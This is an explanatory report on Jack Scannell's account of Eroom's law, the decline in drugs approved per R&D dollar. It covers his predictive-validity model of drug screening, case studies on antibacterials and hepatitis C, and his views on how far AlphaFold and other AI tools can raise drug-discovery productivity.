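# Eroom's Law, Predictive Validity and AlphaFold: Jack Scannell's Account of What Limits Drug Discovery

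## Eroom's law and the four causes proposed in 2012

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist who became an investment analyst covering drug companies, named the trend in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a paper he wrote with Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend runs opposite to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

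This decline happened while the tools of drug discovery improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016) collected some of the figures in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and the labour needed to work out a protein's shape with X-rays fell to a thousandth or less of what it had been. Yet the cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley reasoned that either powerful opposing forces outweighed the gains or many of the gains were illusory. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predict protein shapes by computer, continue the trend toward cheaper tools, so the explanation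 for the earlier rise in drug costs bears on what to expect from them.

### From a target to an approved drug

A modern drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug is meant to act on. Researchers choose it because they think blocking or boosting it will help people with a particular disease. They then look for compounds that bind to it, often by high-throughput screening, in which machines test a large collection of compounds against the target. The compounds that bind are called "hits". Chemists make variants of the hits, test them, and use the results to design the next batch. They repeat this design-make-test loop until they have a "lead", a compound promising enough to develop further.

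In the preclinical work that follows, researchers give the compound to cells and animals to see whether it has the desired effect in something resembling the disease, and at what dose it does harm. Compounds that pass are then tested in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for early evidence of benefit, and phase 3 trials test for benefit in large groups. The company then submits its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, whose review normally takes 10 to 12 months.

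Every stage filters out candidates, and the cost per surviving candidate rises. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that around 90% of projects fail in human trials, even though nearly all of them had presumably worked well in cells and mice. Those failures account for most of the cost of an approved drug, so a company would save far more by spotting them earlier than by running its early screens more cheaply.

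### How the 2012 paper measured the decline

The measure is a simple ratio:

efficiency in a given year = new drugs approved that year ÷ industry R&D spending that year, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars

The numerator counts what the FDA calls new molecular entities and new biologics, which are active ingredients it had not approved before, including medicines such as antibodies that come from living cells. A new dose or tablet form of an old drug does not count. The denominator is spending by the drug and biotechnology industries, including money spent on failures but excluding research that governments and charities pay for. The spending figures come chiefly from the annual survey of PhRMA, the trade association of large drug companies in the United States.

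A drug approved this year reflects spending from many earlier years, so comparing approvals with spending in the same year is crude. Scannell and his colleagues reran the series with a five-year delay between spending and approval and found much the same slope. The decline was also fairly similar from one decade to the next, which makes it hard to blame on a single event.

The arithmetic is correct, since sixty years contain 60 ÷ 9 ≈ 6.7 halvings, and 2 to the power 6.7 is a little over 100. The cost of a new drug grew about 8% a year faster than inflation. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a blog post on the 2012 paper, puts the cost at $2.17 billion per drug by 2010, including failures. Extending the trend back to 1950 gives roughly $21 million, in the same money.

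Scannell acknowledges in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that the number of approvals is a crude measure of progress. It gives the same weight to a drug that transforms the treatment of a disease and to one that offers a marginal gain, and an FDA approval today differs from one in the 1960s. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can estimate them very precisely, partly because doctors go on learning how to use a drug for decades after its launch. Approvals ran at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so the decline in productivity comes entirely from increased spending.

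### The four causes

Scannell holds that a good explanation must account for both the size and persistence of the decline. The 2012 paper proposed four causes, each with a nickname.

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) calls the first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle to sell anything if every new song had to beat the Beatles, their whole catalogue were free, and nobody ever tired of it. Drug companies face a similar problem because a drug works as well after its patent expires as before, but generic copies often settle at about a tenth of the branded price. Generics made up around a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one has to persuade doctors and insurers that it beats pills that cost very little.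 Many companies respond by moving to diseases with no good cheap treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record. Even a successful new drug tends to be added to older treatments rather than replace them. In May 2026 the FDA approved baxdrostat, a blood-pressure drug, for use in combination with other blood-pressure drugs, according to FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The problem grows over time because each good drug eventually becomes a cheap generic that later drugs have to beat.

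"The cautious regulator" refers to the tendency of drug rules to tighten after scandals and seldom loosen again. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, for example, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. Scannell would now rename this cause because, he told Lubroth, the label seems to blame the regulator, when the regulator probably reflects what society expects. Researchers in the 1950s treated patients as "experimental material", and few people would want to go back to that, however productive it may have been.

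"Throw money at it" is the habit of meeting problems with more staff and bigger budgets. The habit was profitable because the industry earned unusually high returns on research from at least the 1960s to about 2000, and large budgets also carried status. R&D spending has grown from roughly half of the industry's net income in the early 1960s to more than all of it today. Unlike the Beatles problem, this cause could in principle reverse when money runs short, and Scannell thinks the habit has probably changed a bit since returns began to fall around 2000.

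The last cause, the "basic research–brute force bias", is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a compound will prove safe and effective in people. Scannell's best illustration involves Warrington, the chemist among the 2012 authors, who worked with the pharmacologist James Black in the early 1970s on drugs to reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls it, the team did some of its testing in live animals, where a single experiment could show how well a compound suppressed acid, how the body handled it and what side effects it had. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds.

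By the 1980s and 1990s companies had largely switched to screening against single proteins, which was faster and easier to scale up. Early on, they optimised first for binding strength. The resulting compounds often had other important faults, and by the time more realistic tests exposed these, chemists could not fix them. Success rates in human trials did not improve. The summary accompanying Lubroth's interview describes them as flat for fifty years, while Scannell and Bosley write that candidates were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

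Scannell still considers this fourth cause generally correct but says he would describe its contents differently. His later explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how well a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking in patients. The first three causes made drug discovery harder, while the fourth is a claim that some of the gains were illusory. The 2012 paper did not estimate how much of the hundredfold decline was due to each cause, and the causes overlap. For instance, a stricter regulator demands larger trials partly because there are already good drugs to compare against.

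### The dispute over low-hanging fruit

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) argues that a simpler explanation, common in the industry, is weaker than it looks. According to that explanation, earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit and only hard problems remain. One of the paper's objections is that this reasoning tends to be circular, because people judge a discovery easy once somebody has made it and a disease hard while nobody has cured it. Without a measure of difficulty that is independent of who succeeded, the explanation would fit any record of successes and failures.

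The 2012 paper also compared estimates of the number of possible targets with the number that existing drugs use, and concluded that decades' worth of targets remained. In the OECD essay, Scannell similarly writes that unexploited targets appear plentiful and that the number of compounds chemists could make is effectively infinite.

The low-hanging fruit explanation is that new drugs are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found, whereas the Beatles problem is that new drugs, which may be no harder to find, are worth less because of the drugs people already have. The two are hard to tell apart in the case of antibiotics, nearly all of which companies discovered and launched before 1970. Perhaps the easy ones ran out, or perhaps cheap generics removed the reason to look for more, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

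In his later essay, Scannell partly accepts the rival explanation. He lists the exhaustion of opportunities as one of two broad explanations for the decline, and accepts that generics have pushed research towards diseases that may be intractable. He agrees that the remaining problems are harder, but denies that researchers are short of ideas. He argues that ideas for treating these diseases are relatively easy to propose, but that companies lack laboratory models that could pick out the good ones, so they have to find out in expensive human trials.

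### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. According to Scannell's essay, a 2020 paper by Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, reported a modest upturn. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) also described a recent increase in productivity. Scannell's latest description is less optimistic. He told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010.

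Approvals have clearly risen. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 novel drugs in 2025, against an average of 38 a year since 2007. Annual totals vary widely, from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018 and 37 in 2022, so one good year is weak evidence of a trend. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks the agency's own list, had reached 57 approvals by November 24, 2026, two short of the 2018 record. According to Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026), 79 new active substances reached patients worldwide in 2025, although development times were as long as at any point in the past decade.

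Spending has also grown. IntuitionLabs' *Pharma R&D Spending 2026* (2026) reports a total of about $185 billion at 25 large drugmakers in the latest financial year, but this covers only part of the industry, so it cannot simply extend the 2012 series. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which draws on the accounts of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, allows a better comparison. It puts the cost of a novel drug above $3.5 billion. American consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2023, so that is roughly $2.5 billion in 2010 dollars, not far above the $2.17 billion at the end of the original series. The two estimates use different methods, but together they fit flat productivity better than either a recovery or a continued halving every nine years.

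Large companies' own projects look worse. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the cost of developing a drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to nearly $2 billion by 2019, while the expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.5%. These figures are weaker evidence about the whole industry because, as Scannell points out, companies attract attention after a big success and then tend to drift back towards the average. A sample of prominent firms can therefore decline when the industry as a whole does not. He still agrees that returns across the industry have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, though the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity may have raised them slightly of late.

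Drugs for rare diseases also account for much of the rise in approvals. Half of the novel drugs in the FDA's 2025 count had orphan designation, which the agency gives to treatments for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had fallen as approvals rose, so a count of drugs overstates the gain to patients as a whole. Scannell attributes the upturn partly to genetics. When a disease has a simple genetic cause, researchers can identify the patients who share it and build laboratory models that predict fairly well how a drug will affect those patients. Genetics has helped much less in building such models for common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

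## Why a slightly better test can beat many more tests

For most diseases, researchers choose between drug candidates using tests that predict results in patients rather poorly. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to compare the benefits of making a test more accurate with those of testing more candidates. They concluded that a small gain in accuracy can do as much good as a very large increase in the number of candidates tested.

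### The model

The model applies to any decision tool, meaning anything researchers use to score candidates and decide which to advance. Examples include a screen, an animal experiment, a computer prediction or a committee's judgement.

Each candidate has a score on the decision tool, Y, and a true clinical value, R, which researchers would learn only by testing the candidate fully in people. Y and R are jointly normal, so each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The correlation between them, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the tool's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the tool ranks candidates exactly as results in patients would, and if ρ is 0, its ranking is no better than chance.

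A candidate passes if Y reaches one threshold, y, and it is good if R reaches another, r. The positive predictive value is the share of passing candidates that are good:

positive predictive value = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

Companies care about this share because a bad candidate that passes will fail later, at greater expense.

The model represents higher throughput as a stricter threshold y. A laboratory should expect to test 100 candidates to find one in the top hundredth, and 10,000 to find one in the top ten-thousandth, so testing more candidates lets a company set a stricter threshold. This helps when the tool is good, but when it is poor, a candidate's very high score usually comes from something unrelated to its effect in patients.

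### A worked example

Suppose 1% of candidates are good. The table gives the positive predictive value for several levels of throughput and predictive validity. These percentages were calculated from the formula for this report and do not appear in the paper.

| Candidates tested for each one that passes | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 12% | 35% | 52% |
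| 100,000 | 7% | 15% | 46% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 19% | 57% | 79% |

If a company tests 10,000 candidates for each one it passes, using a tool with ρ = 0.5, about 35% of the candidates it passes will be good. Ten times the throughput would raise that to 46%, and a hundred times would raise it to 57%. Improving the tool to ρ = 0.6 at the original throughput would raise it to 52%, the same as increasing throughput about 40-fold.

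Scannell and Bosley claim that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in throughput. In this example, it offsets a 10-fold change but not a 100-fold one. With a worse tool, it can offset both. Going from ρ = 0.2 to 0.3 raises the positive predictive value from 6% to 12%, whereas a hundred times the throughput raises it only to 9%. The trade-off also depends on how rare good candidates are. If only 1 in 100,000 is good, going from ρ = 0.5 to 0.6 is worth about a tenfold increase in throughput.

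*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 1 candidate in 1,000 is good. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 in that example doubles the positive predictive value from 5% to 10%, again about the same effect as 40 times the throughput. Few biologists would notice such a difference in a tool. In a talk with the same title, Scannell admitted that he would once have seen no real difference between a graph with a correlation of 0.6 and one with 0.7.

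Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with distributions other than bell curves and often, but not always, got similar answers. A bigger limitation is that the comparison leaves out costs, so the model shows that better tests are worth a lot but not that they are the cheapest way to improve. A company can get ten times the throughput by buying more machines, but it may not know how to raise the correlation by 0.1 for a disease like Alzheimer's.

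### Several tests in a row

Real projects use a series of tests, but a single good test can outperform several mediocre ones combined. Scannell and Bosley compared these arrangements for a case in which a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. They assumed that the tests correlate with each other exactly as well as they correlate with clinical value. A single test with ρ = 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also has the highest positive predictive value of the three arrangements.

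The mediocre tests do badly because each one rejects good candidates as well as bad ones. With four tests at ρ = 0.3, researchers screen about 739 candidates for each good one they find, and 52% of those that pass are still bad. The lost candidates are easy to overlook because nobody finds out that a rejected compound would have worked.

How much a second test adds also depends on how closely it agrees with the first. Suppose a company screens compounds against an isolated protein and then confirms the hits with another test on the same protein. The two tests will probably agree, but if the protein matters little in patients, both will be wrong for the same reason. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even lower the positive predictive value when it correlates strongly with the first test and only weakly with clinical value. The second test then mostly selects for whatever the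 two tests have in common. Agreement between laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts results in patients.

Tests are more useful together when they are wrong for different reasons, although researchers have to screen more candidates to find any that pass them all. Scannell told Lubroth that this "uncorrelated wrongness" persuaded him to co-found Etheros, a company developing drugs for neurodegenerative disease. The compounds had shown benefits in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from crushed spinal cords to normal ageing. Each of those models may be a poor guide to patients, but they are unlikely to all have the same flaw. Scannell has a financial interest in the company, and the animal studies don't show whether the compounds work in people.

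The model takes the starting pool of candidates as given. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by the share of good ones that pass divided by the share of bad ones that pass. If a test passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad, the ratio rises eightfold. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that a better starting pool would also raise the final ratio, but they leave that subject to existing research on designing compound libraries and using protein structures to design drugs.

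### Why good models might fall out of use

Scannell and Bosley used their mathematical model to propose an explanation for the hundredfold rise in the cost of a new drug. A laboratory model that predicts patients' results well soon leads to good drugs. Those drugs become cheap generics, companies lose interest in the disease, and the laboratory model falls out of use. A poor model leads to few good drugs, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better. The average predictive validity of the models in use therefore declines over the decades. Small changes in ρ can offset large changes in throughput, so even a modest decline could have cancelled out much of the gain from faster tools.

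This is a version of the low-hanging fruit explanation in which good models ran out. The 2022 paper contrasts models of stomach acid secretion, which led to two very successful classes of drug, with cancer cell lines, which researchers have used for decades despite high failure rates in trials. In some fields the best model was the patient. Singh and Scannell's 2025 article in Drug Target Review notes that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Stricter standards have since made that much harder.

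Scannell and his co-authors also think that companies sometimes chose worse tests than they needed to. Managers can easily measure how many compounds a laboratory tests per week, but they can at best make an educated guess at a test's predictive validity. A company that judges its laboratories by what it can measure will tend to favour fast tests over accurate ones.

### Antibacterial drugs and hepatitis C

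The paper's main example of that mistake is antibacterial drugs. Around 1930 Gerhard Domagk, a scientist at the German company Bayer, tested a few hundred dyes on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because it becomes active only after the body converts it. Further chemical work led to Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug.

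By 1995 the industry had switched to screening compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. Researchers chose proteins that were essential to many kinds of bacteria and had no close human equivalent, so that a drug might kill the bacteria without harming the patient. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found five leads but no broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens, using collections that totaled around 10 million compounds, and produced no credible candidate.

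Scannell and colleagues show that their model could account for this. If 1 compound in 1,000 is good, the top scorer among 200 compounds on a test with ρ = 0.8 is more likely to work than the top scorer among 10 million on a test with ρ = 0.2. By the same formula, about 11% of compounds in the top 1 in 200 on the better test would be good, against about 2% of those in the top 1 in 10 million on the worse one. Nobody measured either correlation. Scannell and colleagues chose 0.8 and 0.2 to show that a large enough gap would explain the outcome.

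Their biological evidence is more convincing. Compounds that bound to an isolated protein often could not enter a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumped them out. Many of the genes that bacteria need in a dish also turned out to differ from those they need inside a host. A compound that cured an infected mouse had already overcome both problems.

Other explanations are possible. The compound collections of the 1990s were poorly suited to antibacterial work, and GlaxoSmithKline wanted drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder than what Domagk achieved. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemistry was limited too, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with methods similar to his. The second reply only partly answers the objection, because those earlier successes may have used up the easier compounds. A fair comparison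 would also include the 1930s screens that found nothing, as well as Domagk's famous success.

Hepatitis C is a cleaner case because we can compare the same disease before and after a new test. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test whether a compound stopped it from multiplying. A decade later, a group led by Lohmann created the replicon, a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside cultured liver cells. Researchers could add a gene that made the cells glow, which showed how much the replicon was copying itself. Replicons helped them discover most of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the virus, and refine drugs in all of those classes. The new treatments cured patients quickly and replaced older ones that were hard to tolerate and often failed.

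The replicon lacked several parts of the real virus, so a good test does not have to copy the disease completely. It has to include the biology that matters and give consistent results. Unlike Domagk's mice, the replicon also worked in high-throughput screens, and the authors agree that it is best to have both quality and quantity. However, the case does not show the effect of a 0.1 improvement, because researchers went from almost no usable test to a good one.

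### Can anyone measure predictive validity?

To measure ρ directly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including ones that failed in the laboratory. Ethical and practical constraints prevent this, so data from human trials omit nearly every candidate the tests rejected. Even with a fair sample, researchers would need results on hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. *Connecting Preclinical Models to Patient Outcomes* (2025), which proposes a dataset for measuring predictive validity in colorectal cancer, reports that no branch of drug development measures it routinely.

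So nobody has observed the historical decline in predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley call it a hypothesis and infer it largely from the decline in productivity it is supposed to explain. Their explanation therefore risks the same circularity as the low-hanging fruit explanation, if a model is judged good or bad by whether it led to drugs.

In the model, good candidates become rarer as treatments improve, because a new drug has to be better to count as good. In the worked example, if their share falls from 1% to 0.1%, the positive predictive value at ρ = 0.5 falls from 35% to about 10%, although the test is just as valid. Competition from cheap generics could therefore produce much of the same pattern of failure without any decline in ρ. Some diseases may also be untreatable with drugs. Scannell pointed out in his talk that researchers could model a lost limb very accurately in an animal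 and still never find a drug that regrows it.

The authors' answer is that companies already rely on beliefs about predictive validity whenever they choose a test, so even a rough check would be an improvement. Scannell and colleagues propose judging a test under four headings:

- how well it reproduces the biology of the disease;
- whether its doses, timing and measurements match those in patients;
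- whether the experiments are unbiased and repeatable;
- its "domains of validity", meaning the diseases and treatments for which its results are likely to hold.

Such a check can reveal a problem before a trial does. In 19 animal studies of tirilazad, a stroke drug, researchers typically gave the drug 10 minutes after the stroke. In the human trials, which failed, the typical delay was five hours. Cancer researchers likewise relied on fast-growing cells and found drugs that worked best in fast-growing cancers. In both cases, researchers could see the mismatch without knowing the trial results, which partly answers the charge of circularity.

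The authors recommend writing down the criteria before choosing a model. They also ask evaluators to estimate the correlation, with a range of uncertainty, instead of giving a mark out of five. For Alzheimer's disease, they expect an expert to need several weeks to set the criteria and another week or two for each rodent model. Where many drugs have already reached patients, researchers can also run those drugs through the test and compare its scores with the known results. This is easiest for toxicity, because every drug has to go through safety testing.

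Human genetics provides some independent evidence. Projects whose target has genetic support are about twice as likely to succeed as those without it, and researchers can check for that support before a trial begins. This shows that better evidence at the start improves the odds, but it offers little evidence on whether the average test got worse after 1950. Scannell has also suggested dividing companies' old projects into two groups, using one to work out which features of a test predict success and the other to check the answer. Nobody had done this at the time of his talk. When a listener asked for a model that had looked good on evaluation and then failed, he said he had not looked for one. Looking for such models would test the checklist more fairly than explaining known failures afterwards.

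### Why few people pay for better tests

Scannell and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in better tests because an inventor can patent a compound but captures little of the value of a better test. Once a company publishes early trial results, its competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the model that identified it. Sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, earned so much money that its price became a political controversy, but few politicians have heard of the replicon tests that made such drugs possible. University researchers also have little reason to develop better tests, because spending years checking whether a mouse model resembles a human disease seldom leads to a prestigious paper.

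People inside companies may also keep quiet about bad models. Scannell told Lubroth that specialists usually know more about the weaknesses of their models than he does, but fear their programmes will lose funding if they discuss them openly. A review of 28 brochures written for doctors running first human trials found that fewer than a third tried to justify the choice of animal model, and none discussed the alternatives. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same disease share the cost of better tests. Scannell and some of those colleagues have worked for or advised businesses that would benefit from such spending.

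Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, add that the industry's standard way of valuing a project ignores the quality of its tests. Analysts multiply the expected reward by the chance of passing every stage, then subtract the cost of each stage weighted by the chance of reaching it. But a test's pass rate combines two different things:

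chance of passing = (share of candidates that are good × chance that a good one passes) + (share that are bad × chance that a bad one passes)

Suppose 10% of drug candidates are good. One test passes 80% of the good candidates and about 13% of the bad ones, so it passes 20% of all candidates, and 40% of those are good. A second test passes 20% of both good and bad candidates, so it also passes 20% overall, but only 10% of those are good. An analyst who looks only at pass rates would value the two tests equally.

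The 2025 model instead uses three quantities: the result a trial reports, the true effect it is meant to measure, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. Predictive validity is the correlation between the last two. In one example, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of a profitable drug after a successful trial by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. The trial's chance of success stays at 39% throughout.

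The second gain is small because the trial is easy to pass. Only about 2.3% of candidates in the example are good enough to be profitable, so even if a perfect trial passed 39% of all candidates, only about 6% of those that passed would be good. An improvement of 0.1 is therefore worth much less when a test is already accurate and lets many candidates through.

Mellnik and Scannell can put a price on a better test by linking several stages together. If the test raises the final chance of a profitable drug by one percentage point, and such a drug would be worth $100 million, the test is worth $1 million for that candidate. The same test is worth more if the market is larger or if the later tests are good enough to preserve its advantage. Users still have to supply their own estimate of predictive validity. Scannell has used this kind of valuation with Emulate, a company that makes chips lined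 with living cells to detect liver damage. He has also used it to help other companies argue that investors were underrating their tests. He told Lubroth that these companies often could not say how much their tests were underrated.

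## Where protein structure prediction fits, and what Scannell has said about it

AlphaFold helps mainly with the early part of a drug project, in which researchers look for compounds that bind to a target and then improve them. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Researchers can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is much harder. According to an interview on the radio programme Science Friday, a single structure takes a year or more of a doctoral student's time and perhaps $100,000.

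AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the order of the protein's amino acids, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Google DeepMind trained it on structures that researchers had worked out by experiment. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). These covered almost 99% of human proteins, according to *Reflecting on DeepMind's AlphaFold artificial intelligence success* (2021), an article from the Institute of Cancer Research in London.

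AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. It also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules (the class that includes most pills), and predicts how they fit together with a protein. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, uses this kind of prediction to design drugs. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to 'Solve All Diseases' with AI*, an interview with Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg, AlphaFold 3 cuts the time it takes to understand how two molecules interact from months to minutes.

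A structure can show whether a target has a pocket that a small molecule could fit into, which helps researchers judge whether a drug could act on it. They can then use a computer to fit millions of compounds into the pocket and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory. Once they find a compound that binds, its position in the pocket suggests which atoms to change to make it bind more tightly or stop it binding to similar proteins. A predicted structure has to be accurate in fine detail for all of these uses, especially around the pocket.

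Even a perfect protein structure doesn't show whether acting on the protein will help patients. If a protein plays no part in Alzheimer's disease, its structure may lead chemists to a compound that binds well to it but does nothing for the disease. AlphaFold's developers don't claim that it solves this problem. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, says in Web Directions' *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, "We are not a model of the entire cell." Jaderberg thinks that solving all diseases would take "half a dozen AlphaFolds".

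The direct savings are also small compared with the cost of a drug. Fifty experimental structures at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, about 0.14% of the $3.5 billion that a new drug now costs. To raise the industry's productivity much, AlphaFold will have to improve researchers' decisions or let them pursue targets they could not work on before.

### The precedent of X-ray crystallography

Before AlphaFold, researchers obtained most structures by X-ray crystallography, which involves growing crystals of a protein, firing X-rays at them, and working out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. According to figures that Scannell and Bosley quote from the 2012 paper, the labour required had fallen at least a thousandfold in 50 years, and databases of structures had grown 300-fold in 25 years. Chemists used the new structures to improve their lead compounds, but productivity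 still fell.

So cheap and plentiful structures were not enough to stop the decline, though drugs might have become even more expensive without them. Many of the new structures also came too late to affect the drugs in Scannell's original series, which ends in 2010, because the 300-fold growth ran until about 2012 at the latest and a drug usually takes more than a decade to get from a target to approval.

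The precedent doesn't rule out a larger advance doing more, either. Crystallographers worked on one protein at a time, and many important proteins, especially those in cell membranes, were very hard to crystallise. AlphaFold gave researchers a prediction for nearly every human protein at once. If the lack of a structure was holding up work on some valuable targets, the earlier gains may never have reached them. The precedent is most convincing for diseases where nobody knows which protein to target, because researchers have that problem whether structures are predicted or experimental.

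Scannell told Lubroth that anyone who expects AI tools to raise productivity should explain why they will succeed when other huge improvements did not. His examples were DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography, genetically altered animals and the manufacture of proteins in engineered cells.

### Scannell's statements on AI from 2023 to 2026

Scannell seldom, if ever, refers to AlphaFold by name. His comments on protein folding date mainly from 2023, before AlphaFold 3, and his later comments mostly concern AI in drug discovery as a whole. Taken together, they are not an overall assessment of AlphaFold.

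In the OECD essay, published in 2023, Scannell grants that AI has made "real progress" on protein folding. But he expects it to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because the areas where AI has advanced most are rarely the ones that limit drug discovery. He thinks AI will help most with chemistry. He argues that for many diseases that still lack good treatments, the data are too poor to train an accurate system. Researchers can't expect reliable data on which drugs are good from a laboratory model that is bad at identifying them.

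He also points out that biologists and computer scientists had worked together on protein folding for decades while productivity fell. This argument is weaker than the one about data. Earlier programs predicted most structures poorly, so their failure to make drugs cheaper is weak evidence about what an accurate program might do.

He went into more detail in *Jack Scannell*, a podcast episode with Christian Soschner recorded around the start of 2023. He said better algorithms were only part of the reason for the advance in predicting protein folding. The rest was data from crystallography, which had given researchers a large set of known structures they could use to check whether a prediction was right.

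Most of biology has no comparable set of known answers, and Scannell used liver damage as an example. It ought to be one of the easier things to predict, because many drugs have been tested both in the laboratory and in patients. But researchers have usable data on perhaps a thousand drugs at most, and the best human measure is a rough five-point scale. Drugs with the worst score may have little in common. One might harm anybody who takes 30 tablets, another only the one person in a thousand with a particular mutation, and a third might cause a rare allergic reaction. Predicting whether a drug will work is even harder than predicting liver damage.

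For a fuller treatment, he recommended the papers of Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021). *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* examines how chemical and biological data differ from the data behind AI's successes in other fields. He joked that he might admire the papers because they put his own prejudices better than he could. He told Soschner that he did not want to claim more expertise in AI than he had, and that he had professional interests in some AI drug companies.

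Scannell compared drug research to a hurdles race, in which a new technology may get a runner from the second hurdle to the third much faster without helping at the others. The comparison fits structure prediction well, but some steps in drug research matter far more than others, and a tool that helped with the hardest one would make a large difference to the whole process.

By 2025 he was more critical of how companies were using AI. In their Drug Target Review article, Singh and Scannell write that some early AI companies had just automated laboratory models that did not predict results in patients. The companies chose models that suited machine learning, even when they captured human disease poorly. Singh and Scannell call such models "false positive-generating devices" and argue that running them faster produces more failures in expensive trials. They see the same pattern in earlier technologies,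 including computer-aided drug design and high-throughput screening.

Scannell said in his mid-2026 interview with Lubroth that feeding AI data from poor biological models simply increases "the number of wrong answers you can ...".

That remark is about the number of wrong answers, not their share. In the model from the 2016 paper, a company that tests more candidates with a poor tool, but still advances only the best few, ends up with slightly better candidates. It does harm if it uses the extra speed to put more candidates into trials, or if it gives up a better test for one that is easier to automate. Scannell says he comes across AI companies that plan to switch tests in this way. He told Lubroth that, at best, they will test more virtual compounds against a good computer model of irrelevant biology.

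He was much more positive about companies that start from human biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He thought Noetik, which he believes starts from human data, belonged in this group, and that Axiom was doing interesting work on predicting toxicity. He also praised Orakl Oncology, Valid Therapeutics and Biotx.ai for taking biology extremely seriously, but he advises these three companies, so his praise is not independent. He said he was partly guessing about what companies do, since he generally sees them from outside.

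### Bottlenecks and the electrified factory

Scannell also told Lubroth that discussions of AI tend to overlook who would profit from it. If AI makes one step of drug research much cheaper while others remain slow, whoever controls the slow steps may collect most of the gain. He has worked with economists on models of the research market, and in some of them, most of the value of a new technology goes to a few big companies at the end of the process. The inventors of a better design tool might then earn little from it, and the industry's overall returns might hardly change.

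He expects something like a gold rush in the parts of drug research where AI works best. High prices for cancer drugs have already drawn so much money into the field that many companies are pursuing the same few targets. He suspects that this has raised failure rates, but said he had not seen a proper analysis. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) similarly argues that when AI speeds up the production of drug ideas, the queue for phase 2 trials gets longer.

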